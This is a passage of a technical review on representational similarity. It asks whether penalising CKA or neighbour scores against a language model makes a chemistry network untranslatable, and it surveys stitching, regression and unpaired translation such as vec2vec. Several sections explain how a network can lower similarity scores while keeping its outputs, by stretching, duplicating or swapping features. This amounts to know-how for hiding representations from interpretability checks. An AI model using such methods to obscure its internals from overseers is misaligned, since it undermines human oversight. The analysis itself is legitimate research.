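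where β is a positive number that sets how strongly the function bends. A larger D always gives a larger D′. With β = 20, squared distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 become 1.73, 1.99 and just under 2.00. The nearest input is still the nearest, so the neighbour score is 1 for every k. But as β grows, CKA approaches

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_{PR}}{N-1}}$$

Here $d_{PR}$ is the participation ratio of the reference embeddings, the estimate of effective dimension from the section on CKA. With 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 16, the limit is 0.04. CKA falls because the bend makes all inputs almost equally far apart. The table of similarities then contains little information beyond each input's similarity to itself, and the small differences that preserve the order of the distances contribute almost nothing to the score.

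The proof assumes that no two inputs share a vector and that the same function applies to every distance. It also needs about as many dimensions as there are inputs, so a layer with 512 neurons could not hold the exact result for 10,000 molecules, although it could for a batch of 128, where the limit is 0.35. The proof is about distances, not outputs. A later layer can undo a stretched feature by changing its weights, but undoing this bend would take a nonlinear computation.

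Ordinary models do not seem to differ from one another in this way. For 136 pairs of vision and language models, Shi and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the two models' squared distances. Allowing any increasing curve instead explained only about another 0.1% of the disagreement in a typical pair. However, the choice of training loss can produce such a bend. Shi and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, two networks trained with different contrastive losses (which pull related inputs together and push others apart) come to agree on the order of distances but not on the distances themselves. In their simulations, no pair of networks agreed on the full order for eight test inputs after 268 million examples, but 94 of 96 pairs did after 17 billion.

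The scores can come apart in the other direction too. Suppose the network's distances equal the language model's plus independent random errors with standard deviation σ, and let ς be the overall spread of the distances. Shi and colleagues show that for many inputs CKA shrinks by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/\varsigma^2}}$$

If the errors are a tenth of the spread, CKA falls by only 0.5%. The same errors could replace many of an input's neighbours if the distances to its nearest inputs differ by less than the size of the errors. So the network could satisfy a neighbour penalty with small disturbances that barely change CKA.

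Penalising both scores would not solve the problem, because the added coordinates lower both. These coordinates have high variance and nothing in common with the language model. The stretched feature also needed these two properties to lower CKA.

These disagreements are easy to overlook because the scores tend to agree on networks that no one has trained against them. Ciernik and colleagues (2025) compared 64 vision models in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* and found that a version of CKA sensitive to local structure correlated strongly with ordinary linear CKA across pairs of models.

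### Calibrating scores against chance

The correction by Gröger and colleagues, which compares a score with scores from shuffled inputs, works for any similarity measure. After many shuffles they take a threshold c that only 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right)$$

If c is 0.88, as it could be for CKA in a small batch, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.17. Studies often report the best match among all pairs of layers. When they do, Gröger and colleagues also take the best match after each shuffle, because the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one.

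They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. However, the models' distances did not match, even among near neighbours.

Shi and colleagues object that the correction itself can remove the trend in CKA. This can happen because the chance level of CKA rises with a layer's effective dimension, so it can rise faster along a family of models than the score does. Calibrating the best match changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 for the LLaMA-1 language models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 for Pythia, another family. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance and kept the cut-off for extreme values, calibrated CKA still rose with size in all four families they tested.

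Researchers also disagree about whether the shared structure is only local. In each representation, You and colleagues linked all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the network with the smallest total link length that connects them all. More capable models shared more of these links, even after calibration, which the team takes as evidence of global agreement. But every such tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links.

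The number of inputs matters as much as the calibration. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared a vision model with a language model at k = 10. The score was 0.135 when they searched for neighbours among 1,024 pairs of images and captions, and 0.008 when they searched among 15 million. In the small set, the ten nearest inputs are often only loosely related, because nothing closer is available. In the large set, the vision model's nearest neighbour for a photo of a car might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of models that both used images, or both used text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large sets. When k stayed at 1% of the set, agreement between vision and language was stable. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the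 details differently. Shi and colleagues reply that the drop in the vision-language score comes at least partly from comparing the models at shorter distances.

Batch size therefore determines which similarities the penalty discourages. With k = 10 in a batch of 128, the neighbours are the nearest 8% of the molecules, so the score mainly reflects broad groups such as salts and alcohols. A chemistry network probably needs those groups, and the penalty would do little to reduce finer similarities to the language model. A low score at k = 10 on a million molecules would also prove little, because a network trained without the penalty might score almost as low. A fair comparison would use that network's score on the same molecules with the same k.

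### Similar scores from different features

A high score does not show that two networks represent the same thing. Neuroscience has the same problem with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares representations, including those of brains and artificial networks. RSA lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each representation and correlates the two lists, without taking into account which features produced the distances.

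Suppose the network stores only a molecule's weight, and the language model stores only how unfamiliar the substance is to most people. If unfamiliarity happens to rise linearly with weight across the batch, the two lists of distances match perfectly, so RSA, CKA and the neighbour score all equal 1. The penalty would push the network to discard molecular weight, which it may need for its task, even though the network stores nothing about familiarity. The match would disappear on a batch that included table sugar, which is heavy and familiar, and diborane, which is light and obscure.

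Similarity between real models also depends on the inputs. Ciernik and colleagues found that it varied across 23 sets of images, most of all for pairs of models with moderate similarity. A designer could therefore choose molecules for which the human concept and the chemical features vary independently, so that the penalty can distinguish them. The designer would need to know in advance which human concepts to separate from the chemistry, much as a probe requires labels for them.

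## Why one function allows many representations

The similarity scores can fall while a network's outputs stay the same, because a hidden layer affects the output only through later layers, which can cancel the effect of changes to its representation. Large networks with few constraints on their weights have the most freedom to change their representations this way. Weight decay (a term in the loss that grows with the squared weights), noise in the weights and difficult tasks can all reduce this freedom.

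### The freedom in a two-layer linear network

Recall the two-layer linear network, in which replacing $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden representation but not the output. If the rows of R hold the hidden vectors, the table of dot products between inputs changes from $RR^\top$ to

$$R\,Q^\top Q\,R^\top$$

If the hidden vectors span every direction of the layer, this table stays the same only when $Q^\top Q$ is the identity, that is, when Q is a rotation or a reflection. With 512 neurons, Q has 262,144 entries and as many degrees of freedom. Rotations account for 130,816 of them. The other 131,328 change the table, and all but one of those (the overall scale) can change CKA.

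The hidden representation can also vary in ways that Q does not describe, because the input may contain information that the task does not need. For example, the first layer of the melting-point network could pass on the order in which a file lists the atoms, and the second layer could ignore it or cancel it out. Braun and colleagues derive a formula for all the weights that minimise the squared error on the training data, provided that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output. They sort these solutions into four kinds. In the table, X holds the training inputs, one per column.

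| Kind of solution | What it minimises besides the training error | Do the training data fix the similarity table? |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | $\|W_2W_1\|_F^2$ | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | $\|W_1X\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2$ | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | $\|W_1\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2$ | Yes |

The first two kinds allow almost any hidden representation, including the elephant described earlier. The network's task in that example was to place 16 items in a hierarchy, for instance by answering that a pea is alive, a plant and a vegetable. When the items were arranged as an elephant, the similarities between their hidden vectors had nothing to do with the hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar vectors.

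A network with a single hidden neuron shows why keeping the norm small removes the freedom to rescale features. Suppose the task requires $w_2w_1=4$. The weights 2 and 2 have a sum of squares of 8, while 8 and 0.5 have the same product but a sum of squares of 64.25. Once the weights are balanced, stretching a feature always increases the sum of squares. Rotations leave it unchanged, so the minimum-norm solutions are unique only up to rotations and reflections.

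Rotations do not affect CKA or the neighbour score, so for a minimum-norm network of this type, both scores against a language model depend only on the data. A penalty could lower these scores only by raising the norm or the task error.

### Noise and generalisation

One might hope that ordinary demands on a network, such as working well on new inputs, would fix its representation too. Braun and colleagues prove that in the linear case most of them do not. If random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ disturbs the inputs, the expected loss is

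$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|W_2W_1\|_F^2+\text{constant}$$

The effect of input noise on the error depends only on the product of the two matrices, in which Q cancels. Requiring robustness to input noise therefore selects the least-squares solutions, but their hidden representations are still nearly arbitrary. Error on a second dataset also depends only on the product, so good generalisation does not narrow the choice of representation.

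Noise in the weights has a different effect. An error in an outgoing weight is multiplied by the neuron's activation, and an error in an incoming weight by the outgoing weight. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss grows with

$$\|W_1X\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2$$

which is what the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise. If training stretches a neuron by a factor of ten, an error in its outgoing weight does a hundred times as much damage to the squared error. Noise in the weights therefore selects a representation that the task determines.

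Braun and colleagues also simulated networks that moved at random among the solutions to small regression tasks, and measured how well a linear map could predict one network's hidden activations from another's. The result depended more on the kind of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function. Representations that included irrelevant input predicted those without it well, but prediction in the other direction was poor. A low score can therefore mean merely that one network encodes irrelevant input that the other leaves out. A linear decoder fitted at the start of a random walk also soon failed, although the network's function had not changed. So if a translator fitted before the penalty was applied stops working, that is not evidence that a newly fitted one would fail.

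### Nonlinear networks

No one has fully described the solutions of nonlinear networks, but several changes provably preserve their outputs. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In such a network, training can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. It can also split a neuron into two copies that each have half the outgoing weight, or add a neuron whose output no later layer uses.

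Braun and colleagues tried these changes on ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons that classified handwritten digits. Adding noise to the weights raised the test error faster in the altered networks than in the originals, as in the linear theory. The error rose less in networks with duplicated neurons, since the noise in the copies partly averages out. None of the three changes made the networks more sensitive to noise in the inputs. In a separate test, they altered the activations for 1,024 images so that the activations together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. Keeping the predicted classes is a weaker requirement than keeping the outputs identical, but a designer who monitors only accuracy would not notice the change.

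A newer paper gives the most direct result for a similarity penalty. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer. They prove that the known function-preserving changes act on the hidden activations in only three ways: they add features, duplicate features or rescale them. For ReLU networks, the table of dot products between inputs is then

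$$\sum_{l}\gamma_l\,f_lf_l^\top+\sum_k\eta_k\,u_ku_k^\top$$

Each $f_l$ lists the values of one feature that contributes to the function, with one entry per input. Each $u_k$ does the same for an auxiliary feature, whose effect on the output is zero or is cancelled by something else. Rescaling can set the weights $\gamma_l$ and $\eta_k$ to any positive values without changing the output.

Theiss and colleagues compare this table with a fixed reference table, which could come from a language model. Their score is the correlation between the off-diagonal entries of the two tables, and it is closely related to CKA. As the network gets wider, the range of scores it can reach without changing its function grows to a limit that is the same for every function. If the inputs are affinely independent (no input is a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights), the range extends from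 almost −1 to almost 1 for any reference table. That condition usually holds when the number of inputs is at most one more than the number of values describing each input.

For P inputs, it is enough for the network to have $P(P-1)/2-1$ more neurons than the function needs. With a batch of 128 molecules, this is 8,127 extra neurons. If a one-layer version of the melting-point network needs all of its 512 neurons, a version with 8,639 could have almost any correlation with the language model's table on that batch and still predict the same melting point for every molecule. However, the same weights have to be used for every batch, and 10,000 molecules described by a few hundred numbers each are not affinely independent, so the reachable range over the whole dataset could be narrower. The theorem also does not establish that training would find such weights.

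Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the features, all minimum weight-norm versions of a ReLU network have the same similarity table, regardless of width. In these versions, the auxiliary features disappear, and each remaining feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output.

### Networks with nearly the same outputs

So far the outputs have stayed exactly the same. Real training only makes them good enough, which gives a network another kind of freedom. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), study it for models that choose among labels, including image classifiers and language models that choose the next word. Such a model gives each input x a vector f(x) and each label y a vector g(y), both with M dimensions, and sets the probabilities by

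$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

Earlier work showed that if two such models give identical probabilities for every input, some invertible matrix A converts one model's vectors into the other's, so that $f(x)=Af'(x)$. This result requires the label vectors and the input vectors to vary in all M directions.

Nielsen and colleagues prove that this guarantee can fail completely when the probabilities are only nearly identical. They measure the difference between two models with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs:

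$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)}$$

If there are at least M + 1 labels, the divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their input vectors are far from linearly related.

Their construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions, with the label vectors arranged around a circle and each input's vector pointing close to that of its own label. The second model swaps some of the labels' places on the circle and moves each label's cluster of inputs along with it. Every input is still closest to its own label, but the neighbouring labels have changed, and no linear map undoes the swap. Lengthening all the label vectors in both models then makes the other labels much less likely. If an input vector of length 1 has a cosine of 1 with its own label and 0.5 with the next, the second label is 0.22 times as likely as the first at a label length of 3, and only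 0.0001 times as likely at 18. The two models then differ only on labels to which both assign almost no probability, and the KL divergence gives these almost no weight.

In a simulation of this construction, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the label length rose from 3 to 18. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related representations, never exceeded 0.001. A corollary for ordinary training is that, if every input has one correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to zero loss with representations that are far from linearly related. A model could therefore satisfy a penalty on linear predictability with almost no increase in loss. But if each cluster has moved as a rigid block, a nonlinear map can still recover the original vectors by identifying each vector's cluster and reversing that cluster's movement.

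Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in CIFAR-10 image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. In one run the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another between cars and horses. The test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18), and the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the two models' outputs were not very close (the KL divergence between them was about 1.1).

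Two models do have similar representations if they are close under a stricter distance, which compares the logarithms of their probabilities. On this scale, a change from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred million is large, but it hardly affects the KL divergence. For each label, Nielsen and colleagues divide the log-probabilities by their typical spread and measure how much the difference between the two models varies across inputs. They do the same for each input across labels, and take the largest result, with two small correction terms. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε.

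The dissimilarity is 0 for equivalent representations and about 1 for unrelated ones, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). For M = 512 dimensions, that limit is about 0.001, but the two image classifiers were about 1.55 apart. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) gives a related bound that uses the models' logits, which are their scores before conversion to probabilities. This bound divides the distance by the smallest singular value of a matrix taken from the model, so it becomes loose when that value is close to zero.

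These results hold only for the last layer and only when there are more labels than dimensions. A language model with thousands of dimensions and tens of thousands of possible next words can meet this condition, but the melting-point network cannot, because it outputs a single number. That number depends on only one direction of the last hidden layer, so the network's outputs do not constrain the other 511 directions.

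### The case that hard tasks leave little choice

The opposing view, called contravariance, is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them must resemble one another. The idea comes from neuroscience, where it could explain why artificial networks often resemble brains. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn it into theorems. They distinguish weak alignment, where a linear map plus a constant converts one layer into another, from strong alignment, where individual neurons match one to one, apart from their scale.

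Their first theorem assumes that two ReLU networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers. Each ReLU bends its input at zero, and a linear map that loses no information cannot remove the bend. If inputs fall on both sides of the bend and the next layer uses the neuron, a neuron in the other network must bend at the same place. If the task requires a layer of width d to use at least m neurons in this way, at least a fraction m/d of the layer's neurons have a match in the other network. For example, if the task requires at least 400 of a layer's 512 neurons, at least 78% of the 512 have a match.

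A second theorem extends this to earlier layers. For almost all possible weights, if two networks have no redundant neurons and are weakly aligned at a final layer, they are strongly aligned at all the earlier layers the theorem covers. Transformers are a partial exception because weak alignment carries through their residual connections, but the individual neurons there need not match.

Yamins and Nayebi also prove that none of this protects raw CKA. Their Proposition 22 describes two networks that compute the same function from two uncorrelated features of equal variance. The first has M copies of feature 1 and one copy of feature 2, and the second has one copy of feature 1 and M copies of feature 2. Each network divides a feature's outgoing weight equally among its copies, so the outputs are identical. An invertible linear map also converts one hidden layer exactly into the other. Write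 $q_1$ and $q_2$ for the similarity tables that the two features produce on their own. The networks' tables are $Mq_1+q_2$ and $q_1+Mq_2$, and the cosine between them is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{2M}{M^2+1}$$

CKA is 0.20 with 10 copies and 0.02 with 100. Copying a feature lowers CKA just as stretching one does, but it needs no rescaling, so it works with any activation function. Near-perfect linear CKA guarantees a good linear fit, but a low score does not rule one out. Yamins and Nayebi recommend merging copies and equalising scales before computing CKA, which would prevent the drop in this example, but they propose this for comparing networks, not as a training loss.

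If the theorems apply to the proposed system, they limit what a penalty can achieve. Contravariance concerns two solutions to the same task, so it applies to two versions of a chemistry network, one trained with the penalty and one without. It does not predict that either will resemble a language model. If both versions solve a hard task with no redundant neurons and agree at the final layer, a linear map connects their hidden layers. Any linear translation from the unpenalised version into human concepts would then work for the penalised one too, after one more matrix multiplication. This is an inference from the theorems, which do not mention penalties.

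Researchers disagree about whether real networks come close enough to these conditions. Yamins and Nayebi think trained networks often use a moderate or high share of their neurons, because larger language models keep improving, but they have not measured the share. They also assume that no neurons are redundant and that training does not favour the rare exceptions, and they say both assumptions still need testing. Theiss and colleagues object that developers usually enlarge their models as tasks get harder, so neither the number of spare neurons nor the choice of representations need shrink. The objection seems mathematically right, since the contravariance theorems exclude by assumption the redundancy that allows many representations.

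Experiments nevertheless support the weaker claim that training on more varied tasks makes models' representations more alike when nothing pushes them apart. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models saw code numbers for the cities, not their coordinates. Among models with no task in common, average CKA rose when each model learned two tasks instead of one, and levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers. Most single-task models had learned their task just as well, so better performance does not explain the rise.

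### How much room a penalty has

Theiss and colleagues prove that wider networks can reach a wider range of similarity scores. When Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers with hidden layers of 16 to 256 neurons on a simple artificial task, however, the wider ones ended up with more similar representations. The two results are compatible because the proof covers every representation a network could have, including those that training doesn't produce when similarity goes unpenalized. A penalty pushes training toward these other representations, so convergence among ordinary networks is not good evidence that a penalty will fail to separate them.

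Weight decay limits this freedom, but at common strengths probably not by much. If a feature's incoming and outgoing weights each have a squared length of 1, stretching the feature by a factor of ten raises the sum of squares from 2 to 100.01. With a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0001, this adds about 0.01 to the loss. In the earlier example, the same stretch lowered CKA by 0.8, which would reduce the similarity penalty by 0.4 with λ at 0.5. Weight decay would have to be about 40 times as strong to cancel that reduction, and even then a threefold stretch would reduce the penalty by 0.10 while adding only 0.03 through weight decay. These figures assume that nothing else in the network changes, but they suggest that a penalised network may stay far from the limit described by the minimum-norm theorems.

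The effect of task difficulty is harder to judge. Yunis's diversity penalty failed in language models, which fits the idea that a demanding task leaves less room for different solutions, but CKA still fell in those models. A hard task may therefore prevent the network from finding a truly different solution without preventing a low similarity score. None of these papers includes a direct test, which would train one scientific model at several widths and strengths of weight decay and record how much accuracy falls with each reduction in the score.

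The theory also suggests that keeping weights small could help a designer who wants no human model. In the minimum-norm solutions, the hidden layer drops every feature that does not contribute to the output, so a concept that the task does not need would disappear without a similarity penalty. Ordinary training does not get that far, since Song and Shmatikov could read people's race from networks trained only to classify gender. A human concept that helps to predict melting points would remain even in a minimum-norm solution.

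## Which translations into language still work after a penalty

A lower similarity score helps the designer only if it also makes the network harder to translate into human concepts. Someone with enough paired examples, such as molecules with descriptions, can undo any invertible linear change by fitting a regression. Without pairs, they have to rely on the similarities between inputs, which the penalty changes. No published study seems to have tried either kind of translation on a network trained to differ from a language model, so this comparison rests on algebra and experiments with other networks.

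### What a claim about mappability has to state

Mappability depends on the class of maps, the number of pairs and the error allowed. One way to combine them is to ask how many pairs a translator needs:

$$n_{\mathcal{G}}(\epsilon)=\min\{\,n:\ \mathrm{err}(g_n)\le\epsilon\,\}$$

Here $g_n$ is the map that a stated fitting procedure picks from the class $\mathcal{G}$ given n pairs, and err is its error on new inputs. For the melting-point network, a designer might find that a linear map needs 2,000 described molecules to pick the right description out of 1,000 candidates nine times in ten. If a penalty raises this number to 200,000, translation is still possible but needs a hundred times as much data.

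The error measure matters as much as the number of pairs. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), two methods for translating vectors from one text-embedding model to another produced vectors with average cosine similarities of 0.70 and 0.75 to the correct ones. The better method put the right text nearest, out of 8,192, in 91% of cases, while the other almost never did. A translation that always returns something close to the average vector can have a high cosine similarity without identifying the right text.

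### Regression on paired examples

Let R hold the network's vectors for n molecules, one per row, and let E hold the reference embeddings of their descriptions. If there are at least as many pairs as neurons, and no neuron is a linear combination of the others, least squares gives the map

$$W=(R^\top R)^{-1}R^\top E$$

If training replaces R by RQ, for any invertible matrix Q, the same procedure gives

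$$(Q^\top R^\top RQ)^{-1}Q^\top R^\top E=Q^{-1}W$$

The fitted map therefore contains the inverse of Q, and every new molecule gets the same translation as before.

The number of pairs needed stays the same too. If the features and the errors are normally distributed, the expected squared error on a new molecule is

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{d}{n-d-1}\right)$$

where d is the number of neurons and σ² is the error of the best possible linear map. Q does not appear in it. With 512 neurons, the error is 6.9 times the best possible at 600 pairs, 2.1 times at 1,000 and 1.05 times at 10,000.

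Q does matter when pairs are scarce. With fewer pairs than neurons, many maps fit the data perfectly, and researchers usually pick the one with the smallest weights. Ridge regression also favors small weights, by adding α times the sum of their squares to the error. Both methods rely mostly on large features. Suppose a useful feature has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the rest. With 1,000 pairs and α = 10, ridge regression uses 99% of it. If training shrinks the feature by a factor of 100 and the next layer scales it back up, ridge regression with the same α uses only 1% and needs 10 million pairs to reach 99% again. The translator can avoid most of this loss by choosing a smaller α or by whitening the activations first.

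Noise sets a harder limit on translation. In the earlier example, two neurons store 10b + a and 10b − a, where a is the feature the translator wants and b is irrelevant. If rounding adds an error of 1% of each neuron's spread, half the difference between the neurons still recovers a to within 7% of its spread. With 1,000b in place of 10b, the error is seven times the spread of a, and no number of pairs would let the translator recover a for a single molecule. But the network's later layers receive the same rounded numbers, so training can't hide a feature this way if the task needs it precisely.

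These results only cover linear changes. If training moves whole clusters, or stores a concept as the XOR of two features, a linear regression can fail where a nonlinear map succeeds, though the nonlinear map would probably need more pairs. The best evidence that paired translation still works after this kind of training is Song and Shmatikov's de-censoring, although the penalty there was on a probe, not on similarity.

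### Stitching one network into another

Stitching tests a translation by using it as a layer that joins the early layers of one network, the source, to the later layers of another, the receiver. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) contrasts two ways to fit this joining layer. Direct matching fits it by comparing the two networks' activations. Task-loss matching trains it on the combined network's task, so it only has to deliver what the receiver needs.

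*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* compares task-loss matching with direct matching on pairs of image classifiers that have the same architecture but different random starting points. With task-loss matching, a single affine layer (a linear map plus a constant) gave a stitched ResNet-20 nearly the full accuracy of the receiver. Its worst result, after the first convolutional layer, was still 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching did much worse and failed completely at several layers, though it worked fairly well in the middle of the network.

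This fits Almudévar and Ortega's finding that stitching can succeed where a regression does poorly. In a test on a smaller network, the combined network's predictions improved during training on the task loss, even though the joining layer explained less of the variance. Least squares penalizes errors of the same size equally, whether or not they change the receiver's decision.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) argues that kernel alignment, the family of similarity scores that includes CKA, can bound the error after stitching. High alignment then guarantees that stitching works, but stitching can also succeed when alignment is low, as the network stitched to itself under a CKA penalty shows.

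However, successfully stitching two networks together does not prove that they share information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network to recognise background colours and another to recognise handwritten digits. They stitched a colour network that had never seen a digit into a digit network, and trained and tested the stitch on plain coloured images. The combined network classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every layer they tried, while the digit network scored 99% on its own task. The images contained no digits, so the colour network had no information about digits to pass on.

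Smith and colleagues also replaced the source with random noise arranged in clusters, one per class. When they stitched the noise into a network trained on ImageNet, accuracy was less than 5% at the first two blocks, 97% at the third and 100% at later ones, compared with 76% for the network on real photographs. They think the joining layer mainly needs well-separated clusters, which it can assign to the receiver's classes in any order. Accuracy dropped when they spread the clusters out enough to overlap.

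This is a serious problem for using stitching as evidence of a human model. Suppose the melting-point network puts alkaloids, such as caffeine and nicotine, in one cluster and salts in another. A stitch trained on questions about what people enjoy could map the alkaloid cluster to the part of a language model that deals with stimulants. The combined system would answer many questions correctly, but its knowledge about enjoyment would come from the language model and the stitch's training.

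One response is to restrict the joining layer. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) requires that the layer not give the combined network more capacity than its two halves have. This would not rule out the colour example, where the layer was already simple. The paper attributes such failures to the fact that standard stitching does not consider which input changes each network ignores. For example, changing the background colour hardly affects a digit network's answer but does affect a colour network's.

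A stricter stitch can sometimes tell such networks apart. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined copies of BERT without a trainable layer. The copies came from the same pretrained model and did equally well on a standard language test, but some relied on word overlap and others on grammar. Joining copies from different groups lowered accuracy considerably in the last quarter of the layers, while joining copies from the same group barely lowered it. This method only works for networks that already use the same coordinates, so it would fail after a simple rotation.

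### Translation without paired examples

Jha and colleagues built vec2vec, a method that needs no paired examples. They had in mind a leaked database, where an attacker has many vectors from an unknown text-embedding model but neither the texts nor the model. The attacker can run a different embedding model on other texts and knows roughly what the hidden texts are, for example that they are in English.

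The method learns a translator in both directions through a shared space. Call the two embedding spaces 1 and 2. An input adapter, $A_1$ or $A_2$, is a small network that converts vectors from one space into the shared space. A common network T processes them there, and an output adapter, $B_1$ or $B_2$, converts the result into either space. The translation from space 1 to space 2 is

$$F_1(x)=B_2\big(T(A_1(x))\big)$$

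and $F_2$ goes the other way. Several losses replace the missing pairs:

- The adversarial losses train discriminators, which are classifiers that learn to tell translated vectors from real ones, and train the translator to fool them. Other discriminators do the same in the shared space, where vectors from the two models should become indistinguishable.
- The reconstruction loss penalises any change when a vector goes into the shared space and back to its own space.
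- The cycle loss penalises any change when a vector goes to the other space and back:

$$\|F_2(F_1(x))-x\|^2$$

- The geometry loss keeps the dot products between translated vectors consistent with those between untranslated ones.

A translator trained only with the adversarial losses could produce realistic vectors for the wrong texts. Adding the cycle loss does not prevent this, because the translator could swap texts about cats with texts about cars in one direction and swap them back in the other. Most such swaps would increase the geometry loss, since cats and cars have different neighbours.

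Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two separate sets of a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. Among the five main text models, 14 of the 20 translation directions connected models built on different base networks. In those directions, the translated vector was closest to the correct text's vector, out of 8,192 candidates, 82% to 100% of the time. Untranslated vectors matched correctly about 0% of the time. The other six directions, between models with the same base, are less informative because the untranslated vectors already matched almost perfectly.

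They then used an existing tool to turn translated vectors back into text. For the best pairs of models, a language model judged that the output revealed something about the original for 80% of 50 company emails and 67% of tweets. This is a low bar, since any leaked information counted. One email listed trades for a person named John, and the recovered text mentioned John and future transactions. Other outputs revealed company names, dates and lunch orders.

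The method also failed in ways that matter for a chemistry network:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Medical records, with translators trained on Natural Questions | Right record nearest in 1% to 60% of cases between models with different bases |
| Text models to CLIP, which learned from images and captions | Right text nearest in 0% to 35% of cases |
| Repeated training from 15 random starting points, unrelated models | 3 runs reached 80% accuracy |
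| The same, related models | 14 runs reached 80% accuracy |
| 10,000 vectors from the source model instead of a million | Right text nearest in 1% of cases |
| Training without the geometry loss | Right text nearest in 0% of cases, down from 91% |

The results on medical records show that a translator can fail when the subject changes, even though both models still process English text. The main results also come from the best of several training runs, and someone without pairs would need another way to recognise a good run. The last result in the table matters most here because it means vec2vec relied on similar geometry in the two spaces. Removing the cycle loss or the discriminators for the shared space also reduced accuracy to 0%, so vec2vec relied on those too.

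### A linear method that depends even more on geometry

A simpler method by Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, drops the adversarial training. It centres the vectors in each space and scales them to unit length, then sorts each space into 20 clusters. Let $S^A$ and $S^B$ be the tables of cosine similarities between cluster centres. The method looks for the pairing π of clusters that maximises

$$\sum_{i,j}S^A_{ij}\,S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$$

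For example, if the clusters for sport and politics are far apart in one space, their partners should be far apart in the other. The method repeats this 30 times, because any single pairing may be wrong. It then describes every vector by its similarities to the matched centres, and pairs each vector in one space with the average of the 50 vectors in the other space whose descriptions are closest. It fits a rotation (possibly with a reflection) to these approximate pairs, applies it, finds new nearest neighbours and fits again. The final map averages several such rotations.

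The method used 60,000 sentences, 8,192 of them for testing, and found the right text in 96% to 100% of cases across the same 20 directions. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec needed one to seven days on a graphics card. Few runs failed, and those that did were still about 90% accurate. So when two text models have similar geometry, translation without paired examples is nearly perfect and takes little compute.

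The sum that Dar maximises is closely related to CKA. Both compare two tables of pairwise similarities, and mini-vec2vec searches for the pairing of clusters that makes the tables match best. A penalty on CKA therefore works directly against this method. Suppose a network has 100 uncorrelated features, each +1 or −1, and training multiplies one of them by 100. After scaling to unit length, the cosine between any two molecules is about 0.99 if they have the same value for that feature and about −0.99 if they don't. The table of cluster similarities then shows little except a split into two groups. If the language model has no matching split, the method will probably pair the clusters wrongly.

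A translator can partly repair this by whitening the network's vectors, which requires only those vectors and no pairs. Whitening turns any invertible linear change into a rotation, which mini-vec2vec can undo. But it also enlarges noise and minor details, so two whitened spaces may have less similar geometry than the originals. Nobody seems to have tested mini-vec2vec on whitened vectors.

### Which translations should survive

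The algebra suggests the following pattern for changes a penalty might cause, assuming many pairs and little noise. Only the regression entries follow strictly from the mathematics.

| Change to the representation | Linear regression with pairs | Translation without pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Works as before | Should work as before |
| One feature stretched | Works as before | Likely to fail without whitening |
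| Large irrelevant coordinates added | Works as before | Likely to fail without whitening |
| Concept stored as the XOR of two features | Fails, but a nonlinear map works | Likely to fail |
| Concept removed | Fails | Fails |

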